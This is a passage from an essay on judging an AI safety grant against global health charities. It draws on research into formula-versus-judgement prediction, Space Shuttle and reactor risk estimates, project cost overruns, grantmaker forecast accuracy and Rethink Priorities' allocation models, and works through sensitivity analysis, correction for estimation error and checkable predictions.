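Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed in 1979 that the formula can be very simple. He measured each piece of information in standard deviations from the average and added the results with equal weights. In one of his examples, judges' predictions of graduate students' marks had a correlation of 0.33 with the real marks, where 1 would be perfect. The simple sum reached 0.60. A formula that copied the judges' weighting reached 0.50, doing better than the judges because it applied their weights consistently and they did not.

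Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule the formula.

These formulas covered many similar cases with clear outcomes, and researchers had checked them against those outcomes. AI catastrophe has no past cases, so no expected-value model of the example grant has been checked this way. A donor who multiplies four guesses is using arithmetic to combine judgements, and Meehl's results are weak evidence about whether that works better than making one overall judgement.

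These comparisons don't favour overall judgement either. The experts who predicted less accurately than formulas could at least find out what happened to some of their patients and students. A grantmaker gets no such feedback about extinction, so the weakness of the models is no reason to think that intuition does better.

The findings apply much better to proxies, such as whether applicants to a fellowship that trains safety researchers later do research. The fellowship can find this out, and it could score applications with a simple sum and compare that ranking with its interviewers' choices. A sum would also remove some of the inconsistency that Sempere found in researchers' individual estimates.

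### Estimates of rare disasters

The Space Shuttle is a closer parallel to AI risk, because people had to estimate the chance of a disaster before one had happened. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and the crew died on two of those flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The table compares that record with estimates from *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which the physicist Richard Feynman wrote for the official inquiry into the Challenger accident, and from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

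| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle or its crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management, before the inquiry | 1 in 100,000 |
| A contractor using engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| A contractor making more use of data, 1983 | 1 in 35 |
| Working engineers, before the inquiry | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA's partial model, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| A similar analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
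| NASA's full models, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Actual record | 1 in 68 |

If management's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. Under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39%.

Management's figure came from judgement rather than a detailed model. Feynman quotes a NASA document that contrasted "numerical probability usage" on uncrewed flights with "engineering judgment" on crewed ones. He asked why management and the engineers had reached such different answers if judgement was to replace numbers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The safety officer's crude count was far more accurate than management's judgement,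 but nobody can make a similar count for advanced AI.

Managers also mistook good luck for safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of the boosters. The erosion was a third as deep as it had to be for a seal to fail in a test, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. People could make the same mistake about AI systems that misbehave without doing serious harm.

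Detailed models did better than management, but they would also have underestimated the risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the real risk at each launch using results from a later NASA model, built with knowledge of both shuttle accidents. They estimated that the risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed model would have given at the time. By the 87th flight, it was still about three times the figure from such a model.

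Missing failure paths push such models low for a simple reason. The modeller lists the ways a system could fail, estimates the probability of each, and adds them up:

P(failure) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The estimate for any listed path could be too high or too low, but an omitted path counts as zero, so including it could only raise the total. Before Challenger, the risks that engineers properly understood made up only about a fifth of the real total.

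Engineers knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but NASA underrated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. In each accident, a fault in one part destroyed another, a kind of failure that is hard to discover by testing parts separately. New designs add a further problem because, as Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, models usually describe a mature rocket whose early faults engineers have already fixed. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems and found that about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% in the long run.

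Estimates of nuclear reactor risk have a similar record. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, about 0.7 meltdowns would be expected in that time. Five occurred at large power stations: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about seven times the expected number, or about four times if Fukushima counts as one event. The comparison is rough, because the study covered two American reactor designs and Chernobyl's was very different.

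At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out backup generators for several reactors. Suppose two generators each fail one time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a flood destroys both, the chance of losing both is about 100 times higher. Testing each generator more precisely would not reveal this added risk.

An estimate of AI risk that adds up the known routes to disaster is probably too low for the same reason, but nobody can calculate the right correction. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five would give 1.9%. But that factor comes from a spacecraft with parts that engineers had designed and tested, and the forecasters may already have allowed for unknown routes.

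Omissions have the opposite effect on a project's estimated benefit. The example grant works only if its researchers make a discovery, companies adopt it, and other conditions are met. If the donor has forgotten a condition, such as companies continuing to use the method even if they lose customers, the true chance of success is lower than estimated. Donors who raise the baseline risk to allow for unknown dangers should also lower the share of that risk they expect the grant to remove, to allow for unknown obstacles.

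Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Space Shuttle's risk barely fell during the first 25 flights and fell significantly only after events such as the loss of two Shuttles made the main dangers obvious. Nobody could learn from human extinction in this way, so any such lessons about AI would have to come from smaller accidents.

### The costs and benefits of public projects

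Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis to choose between roads, dams and railways, and can later check its forecasts against the results. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) did this in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, using what they describe as the largest dataset of its kind. It covers 2,062 public investments of eight types in 104 countries, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2021). Projects tended to cost more and deliver less than planners forecast. Planners overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%, according to Oxford's Saïd Business School, where Flyvbjerg is an emeritus professor.

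If benefits are overestimated by 50%, a project with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 only breaks even. If they are overestimated by 200%, the ratio has to be 3 for the project to break even. The measure is imperfect because it compares forecast benefits with those in the first year of operation, and a railway may take longer to attract passengers. But the errors did not cancel out over the 2,000 projects, as random errors would tend to.

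Space programmes show the same bias. Benjamin and colleagues list four, including the Hubble telescope, that cost between 3 and 4.6 times their original estimates after adjusting for inflation. They cite a NASA report that attributes the overruns partly to a culture of optimism. The optimizer's curse would add to the bias if governments build the projects with the best forecasts.

Errors of this size would matter for the package of protective measures that Shulman and Thornley propose. On their cautious inputs, its benefits are about 1.6 times its cost. Correcting a 50% overestimate would lower that ratio to 1.1, and correcting a 200% overestimate would lower it to 0.5, so the package would cost more than its benefits are worth. With their preferred inputs, the ratio is above 20 and would stay well above 1 after either correction. The example grant would also still save more lives than the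 health charities, since its estimated 41,000 lives are about 20 times what they would save.

This is only limited reassurance, because the planners of roads and dams could learn from thousands of earlier projects. People estimating the effect of AI safety work have no completed cases to learn from, and their estimates differ by a factor of 500,000. The donor can reasonably expect these estimates to be biased in the same direction, but has no reason to expect the bias to be as small.

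Flyvbjerg and Bester did not compare these forecasts with decisions officials made without analysis, so the results don't show that unaided judgement would have chosen better projects. ENR, an engineering trade magazine, reports that they want forecasters to correct new estimates using the actual performance of earlier projects. They also want independent audits, and rewards and punishments based on accuracy. An AI safety funder could use past results to correct its forecasts of staff hired or papers published.

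### What grantmakers predicted

Open Philanthropy asked its staff to attach predictions to their grants, such as a 70% chance that a group would have staff in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false.

He used the Brier score, the average of (probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The staff got 0.217, which is only modestly better. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose every forecast was either 68% or 32% would get about the same score.

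Their probabilities were still fairly well calibrated. For example, events they thought 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only a little more than half the time, but there were just eight of these. At the low end, events with an average forecast of 6% happened 12% of the time.

Prieto notes that staff usually scored their own predictions, and that many predictions were overdue for scoring. Staff also chose what to predict, which may explain why their long-range predictions were as accurate as their short-range ones. They spent seconds or minutes on most predictions, so the exercise measures quick judgement rather than the best a grantmaker can do.

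GiveWell found a similar pattern when it checked 198 forecasts about its own grants (*Making Predictions about Our Grants*, 2024). Its staff were slightly too optimistic about likely events and slightly too pessimistic about unlikely ones. Staff and the organisations they funded also tended to expect work to finish sooner than it did.

A donor can therefore take a grantmaker's estimate of a 70% chance of a successful hire fairly seriously. But this doesn't help the donor judge the claim that the example grant has a 5 in a million chance of preventing extinction, because testing forecasters' accuracy at that level would take millions of predictions about observable events.

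GiveWell has also begun to review whether its grants did as much good as its models predicted. The first two reviews appear in its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), and two of the others in the table come from its webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026).

| Grant | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, cash for vaccinating children in Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
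| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A supplements in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About half of people use them | About a sixth |
| Against Malaria Foundation, bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | About 25% fewer child deaths | About 25% fewer |

The forecasts for New Incentives and the vitamin A grant were off because of their inputs, not the model's arithmetic. New Incentives did better than expected because enrolling each child cost about $20 instead of $40. The vitamin A grant looked worse after new data suggested that fewer Nigerian children lacked the vitamin than assumed, and that more would have received supplements anyway.

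The water grant, of about $65 million, was a bigger disappointment. A separate study in Kenya raised doubts about the charity's own monitoring, and independent surveys confirmed that use of the dispensers was much lower than the charity had reported. GiveWell thinks field staff had mostly departed from the written procedure, for example when choosing which households to visit. It has decided not to renew the funding.

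These later figures are themselves partly model outputs. In its review of New Incentives, GiveWell updated the costs and enrolment numbers but still relied on an older trial for the effect on vaccination. After publishing the review, GiveWell corrected its estimate of the deaths that all its funding for the programme, $120 million, had averted or would avert, from about 27,000 to 45,000. The bed-net review went further than the New Incentives review by comparing children born just before a distribution with those born just after.

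So even in one of the best-measured areas of charity, a careful model can be wrong by a factor of two to five. If the health charities' estimate of $5,000 to save a life were wrong by up to a factor of five, the real figure might be anywhere from $1,000 to $25,000. The example grant would then have to remove between 0.0005 and 0.012 basis points of risk to match those charities. The donor's estimate of 0.05 basis points is above that range, so the uncertainty about the grant's own effect is still the main problem.

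Another grant that GiveWell reviewed is more like AI policy work. Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell directed $13 million to Results for Development, which advised Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia. The share of health facilities that stocked the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government had already wanted to increase the supply. Stocks of several other medicines also rose, but more slowly, which is some evidence that the advice helped.

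A donor who pays a group to advise governments on AI will have the same difficulty telling whether a law would have passed anyway. Adam Salisbury, who led the Tanzanian review, said in the GiveWell webinar that the review had changed how he works. For a possible grant to help India's government expand a welfare programme, he is spending less time on a detailed cost-effectiveness model and more on asking officials what holds the programme back. His colleague Alex Cohen said that New Incentives had been close to GiveWell's funding threshold, and that rejecting it would have been a mistake.

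### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Most of these predictions covered a few years, while estimates of AI risk often run to 2100. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been and found it hard to learn much, partly because many were too vague to score.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare study that checks long-range forecasts against outcomes. In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that countries would break up or their borders would move. The forecasts were scored in 2022.

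Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a simple rule that used the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When they gave a country a better than even chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092), and accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast with longer time horizons as it did on proliferation.

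Judgement can therefore be useful over 25 years, at least on some subjects. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. AI is changing much faster, and experts' accuracy on nuclear weapons didn't extend even to borders. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy here too, with the largest improvement over the longest period.

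Participants also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. They rounded small probabilities to zero or 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. The answers therefore don't show whether a forecaster believed 0.4% or 4%, which is roughly the difference between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Proliferation experts put it at 11% and the others at 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war before 2007, in which the experts would have done worse, scoring 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

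Forecasters who give low probabilities to a disaster will look more accurate every year until it happens. This is one reason to be careful with the early results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, which penalises a forecaster by −ln(p) if an event with forecast probability p happens. The penalty would be 5.6 for a forecast of 0.38% and 3.5 for a forecast of 3%, whereas the Brier penalties would be almost equal, at 0.99 and 0.94. A funder could use the logarithmic score for forecasts of smaller AI accidents, since people would survive to score them.

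## Using a model and judgement together on one decision

Formulas usually predict more accurately than experts in fields where people could check both, but neither has a track record of predicting extinction. A donor can still use each to catch mistakes in the other. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy's staff did this by combining cost-effectiveness models with quantitative predictions, expert discretion, and prompts for the strongest case for and against a grant. The order of the steps matters because people can easily find reasons for an answer they have already seen.

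### The decision and its break-even point

The donor first writes down the choice between giving $10 million to the research programme this year and giving it to the best health charities. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the $427 million it directed in its 2025 financial year will save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. The true cost per life is probably a little lower, because some of that money went to programmes with other aims. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, so another $10 million would hardly change the cost per life.

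Next, the donor takes the most uncertain input, how much an adopted discovery would lower the risk, and finds its break-even value before trying to estimate it. The other guesses about the programme are a 10% chance of a useful discovery, a 20% chance that it is adopted and a 25% chance that nobody else finds it in time, which multiply to 0.5%. The grant has to lower the risk by 0.0024 basis points to match the charities on present lives, so an adopted discovery has to lower it by 200 times as much, or about half a basis point.

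Half a basis point is a thousandth of a 5% baseline risk, about an eightieth of the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a twentieth of the sceptics' 0.1%. The donor can now ask experts whether a method would remove that much of the risk if leading companies adopted it. The experts may disagree, but they don't have to produce a precise figure.

### Separate results for present and future lives

The donor guesses that an adopted discovery would remove 2% of a 5% risk. The grant would then save 41,000 of the people now alive, compared with 2,000 for the charities. If 10^14 future people also count, the grant would save 500 million. An adopted discovery would then have to remove only 0.000008% of the risk for the grant to match the charities.

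The donor should report these two results side by side, because the larger would largely determine any average. The donor can then see whether the decision depends on the value of future people. If both results favour the same option, the donor doesn't need to settle that question.

### Which input changes the verdict

The donor then varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values. The table counts only people now alive. The low values are illustrative, except for the 0.1% baseline risk, which comes from the sceptics.

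| Input | Starting value | Low value | Lives the grant saves at the low value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 5% | 0.1% | 820 | 0.24% |
| Chance of a useful discovery | 10% | 2% | 8,200 | 0.5% |
| Chance that companies adopt it | 20% | 5% | 10,000 | 1% |
| Chance that nobody else finds it in time | 25% | 5% | 8,200 | 1.2% |
| Share of the risk that an adopted discovery removes | 2% | 0.02% | 410 | 0.1% |
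| Chance that any effect is good, if harm would be as large as the benefit | 100% | 40% | 8,200 lost | 52% |

Changing any one of three inputs can reverse the verdict: the baseline risk, the share of it that a discovery removes, or the chance that the work does good. The charities' cost of saving a life would have to fall from $5,000 to about $240 to reverse it, which is implausible. So the donor should spend the remaining research time on those three inputs.

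Varying one input at a time can miss combinations that reverse the verdict. If the chances that the team makes the discovery, that a company adopts it and that nobody else finds it are all at their low values, the grant saves only 410 lives, although none of the three reverses the verdict alone. They could easily be low together, because a weak team is less likely to discover anything or to persuade a company to use it. Rethink Priorities drew each input independently in its 2023 model and warned that overlooked correlations could be decisive. For example, if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, work on existential risk could have a hugely negative expected value.

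### Judgement from people who have not seen the result

Before sharing any of these figures, the donor asks several experienced reviewers to read the proposal, choose between the programme and the charities, and give their reasons. One reader of Rethink Priorities' 2023 model wished its builders had written down their predictions first, since the main results seemed obvious in hindsight. The reader suggested that comparing a model with considered judgements would show where they differ and which of them to change.

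Suppose two of three reviewers prefer the charities. One of the two says AI companies are already working on the same problem. The model already has an input for this, so the donor lowers the chance that nobody else makes the discovery in time from 25% to 5%. In the model, the grant then saves 8,200 lives, still more than the charities would.

The second reviewer thinks the programme might make AI agents easier to sell and so speed up their deployment. The starting model left out harm altogether. After discussing the research plan, the donor puts the chance that any effect is good at 70% and assumes that a bad effect would be equally large. The expected result falls to

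8,200 × (0.7 − 0.3) ≈ 3,300 lives.

The reviewers have found something the model lacked, but their reasons don't fully explain their verdict, because the grant still comes out ahead. The donor should ask what else they had in mind. They may put the chance of a bad effect above 30%, or distrust any calculation that ends in a tiny probability. If they can't say, the donor can record the unexplained gap and give it some weight, with more weight if the reviewers have a good record on similar projects.

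### Correcting the estimate

The donor has not yet allowed for the estimate's own error. Suppose they keep the earlier prior of 200 lives for a typical programme, with a spread of one order of magnitude and an error of two in the estimate. That prior describes the size of an effect and leaves out harm, so the donor applies it to the 8,200 lives first. The corrected mean is about 3,500, and allowing for harm reduces it to

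3,500 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1,400 lives.

The health charities are now slightly ahead on present lives, at 2,000 to the grant's 1,400, but the inputs are too rough for that difference to mean much. The grant would match the charities if its chance of a good effect were 79% instead of 70%. The donor might be able to tell which figure is closer by asking the researchers which methods they plan to publish, or by offering to fund only the part that tests finished models for dangerous abilities.

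A donor who counts 10^14 future people gets a different answer. Before any correction for error, the revised inputs give 40 million lives, and the prior used for present lives doesn't suit a figure that includes a long future. This donor would probably fund the programme unless they ignored chances this small or thought the programme more likely to do harm than good. The two donors disagree about values and the length of the future, and more research on the programme won't resolve that.

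### Predictions to check within two years

If the donor funds the programme, they record predictions about proxies, each with a date and a scoring rule. They might give a 70% chance that the programme hires four researchers within a year, and a 40% chance that an outside team reproduces one of its results within two years. They should also forecast how likely the same outcomes would be without the grant.

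It is also useful to say in advance how a result would change the model. Suppose 80% of the methods that companies eventually adopt get a company trial within two years, compared with 20% of the methods they never adopt. Starting from a 20% chance of adoption, a trial raises it to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%,

and the absence of a trial lowers it to about 6%. The donor can use the new figure when deciding whether to renew the grant. A trial reveals much less about how much of the extinction risk the method would remove, so that input stays uncertain even after a successful grant.

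The donor should make similar predictions for projects they reject. Other funders will support some of these projects, and the projects' results can show whether the donor is turning down good work.

### Three users and three answers

The same estimate can justify different decisions. The corrections raise the example grant's cost from $200 million to nearly $6 billion per basis point of risk reduction, and whether either price is acceptable depends on the funder.

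| User | Most worth paying per basis point | Grant at $200 million | Grant at $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor choosing between AI safety and global health, counting present lives | $4.1 billion | Fund it | Choose the charities, narrowly |
| Grantmaker ranking AI projects | $5.4 million, on NunoSempere's estimate | Reject it | Reject it |
| US government, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs | $65 billion | Fund it | Fund it |

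The grantmaker should treat that rejection with caution, because NunoSempere did not correct his threshold in the way the donor corrected the grant. It is safer to estimate rival projects with the same assumptions. Suppose another programme asks for $4 million and has an 8% chance of a useful discovery, a 30% chance of adoption and a 20% chance that nobody else finds it in time. These multiply to 0.48%, or 0.12% per $1 million, compared with 0.05% for the example grant. If r is the baseline risk, s is the share of it that an adopted discovery removes, and V is the value of what would be lost, then

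(0.12% × s × r × V) / (0.05% × s × r × V) = 2.4.

V cancels out of the comparison, so the second programme is 2.4 times as cost-effective whether V is 8.2 billion lives or 10^16. The baseline risk and the share of it removed also cancel if both programmes address the same danger and their discoveries would be equally useful. The grantmaker can therefore ignore two of the three inputs that could reverse the donor's verdict, but still has to compare the programmes' chances of doing harm.

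Fewer terms cancel when the projects address different dangers. If one programme works on AI and another on engineered diseases, V may be the same for both, but the baseline risks differ. For this reason, Rethink Priorities is less confident in how its *Cross-Cause Fund* divides money among funds for AI, nuclear and biological risks than in its other divisions. If one project prevents extinction and the other prevents a permanent dictatorship, V doesn't cancel either.

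A government setting a budget needs to know when to stop. Suppose it adopts the career calculator's rule that every doubling of total effort removes 5% of the risk. It should keep spending until another basis point costs as much as it is worth, which gives

best total spending = value of one basis point × basis points removed per doubling / ln 2.

At $65 billion per basis point, the best total spending is $2.3 trillion if the baseline risk is 5%, $180 billion if it is 0.38%, and $47 billion if it is 0.1%. By the calculator's figures, the field has spent about $1.5 billion so far. But these totals assume that each doubling of spending removes 5% of the risk. That number is a guess, and reaching even $180 billion would mean relying on it for seven more doublings. If each doubling removed 0.05% of the risk instead, the $180 billion would fall to $1.8 billion, roughly what the field has already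 spent. The government would learn more from raising its budget in stages and checking what each stage produced than from refining the value of a statistical life.

### Rethink Priorities' tools

Users of Rethink Priorities' 2023 model entered a range for each uncertain quantity, including the yearly risk of extinction in future eras. By default, the model counted effects for a thousand years and limited the population to what Earth can support, though users could extend the period and add space settlement. It assumed that a project changes the risk for only a few decades. Rethink Priorities called the model an "inadequate tool for definitive comparisons" and wanted users to combine the results with other evidence.

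In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a newer model, which it uses to divide a pooled fund among charities for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Donors can enter their own views through a free tool called Donor Compass. They choose how much a year of human life matters compared with relieving illness or animal suffering, how much weight to give each of six future periods, and how they feel about risk. Rethink Priorities estimates what each fund achieves and how quickly its returns diminish.

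The last period starts 500 years from now and has no end. A staff member at Rethink Priorities, replying to questions about the launch, confirmed that the estimates largely assume a time of perils, and that this period can dominate a fund's score if it gets any weight meaningfully above zero. The organisation's own allocation drew on 14 worldviews. Five of them, with 30% of the total weight between them, ignored everything beyond 100 years. In the current version, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, each worldview can also discount a period because effects may fade or because nobody knows whether they are good.

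Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much a user's attitude to risk can matter. Its example user values only humans and gives a 10% weight to the period after 500 years. The "sceptical" column reduces the weight of the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes, down to zero for the best 0.1%.

| Fund | Score with no risk aversion | Score when sceptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
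| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

This change alone moves the user's $10 million from biosecurity to GiveWell. The AI fund's score becomes strongly negative because the sceptical setting removes most of the rare, enormous gains but none of the losses. The two scores imply that the AI fund's expected gains exceed its expected losses by at most about 4%. So the chance of doing harm is one of the most important things to investigate in this model, as it is in the example grant.

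Suppose the user gives the sceptical view 80% weight and the risk-neutral view 20%. If the user splits the money between the views by weight, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the user averages the scores instead, biosecurity gets all the money, as it would with any weight above about 4% on the risk-neutral view. The AI fund's average score would be positive only if that weight were above about 96%.

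Philosophers haven't agreed on how to combine moral views, so Rethink Priorities averages the allocations from several methods, nine at the launch and six in the current version. Its *Moral Parliament Tool* addresses this problem by letting users fill an imaginary parliament with delegates for different worldviews, in proportion to their confidence in each. Users also choose the procedure by which the delegates divide a budget among charitable projects. The donor in the example can use such a tool to turn a disagreement about future people into a split of the $10 million, but the choice of procedure may matter as much as the number of delegates.

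### Signs that the combination has gone wrong

People may keep changing a model's inputs until it agrees with their judgement. A donor who wanted to fund the example grant could raise the typical programme's benefit from 200 lives to 400, and nobody could prove the new figure wrong. That change would lift the final estimate from 1,400 lives to 2,400 and put the grant ahead. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* argues that explicit models make such fudging harder, because people have to follow the numbers once they have set them. This works only if they don't reset the numbers after seeing the result. The donor can keep a dated list of changes, with a reason for each, and apply every change to rival projects too.

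Honest modellers can also be biased without noticing. When Rethink Priorities launched its fund, a reader, Nick Laing, worried that researchers with backgrounds in animal welfare and catastrophic risk had made many of the subjective choices. Marcus Davis, the organisation's leader, disputed that description of the team but accepted that no organisation in the field was unbiased. He asked critics to identify particular inputs they thought were wrong, which they can do because the inputs are public. Still, a team with more varied views might notice doubtful assumptions sooner.

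A single number without its range is another warning sign. An estimate that a grant saves 41,000 lives, for example, doesn't show that a plausible change in one input would reduce the figure to 410. A fund has to choose one allocation, and Rethink Priorities accepts that many similar ones are probably just as defensible. It is still preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis, but Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that it has already distributed more than $700,000 by following the model. Checks on some individual inputs are available. For example, raising the launch version's discount for the effects of AI on other causes from 40% to 90% moved little extra money to AI safety. So although a staff member set the 40% figure by informally asking several people, a better estimate would barely change the allocation.

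The most serious sign is a decision that no finding could change. A donor may support the programme however badly the research goes because they multiply by 10^16 future lives, or reject it whatever the results because they dismiss all speculative work. Before the reviewers reply, the donor can write down what would reverse the decision, such as evidence that the programme's methods mainly help companies deploy AI sooner. If they can't think of anything, neither the model nor the reviewers will affect the decision.
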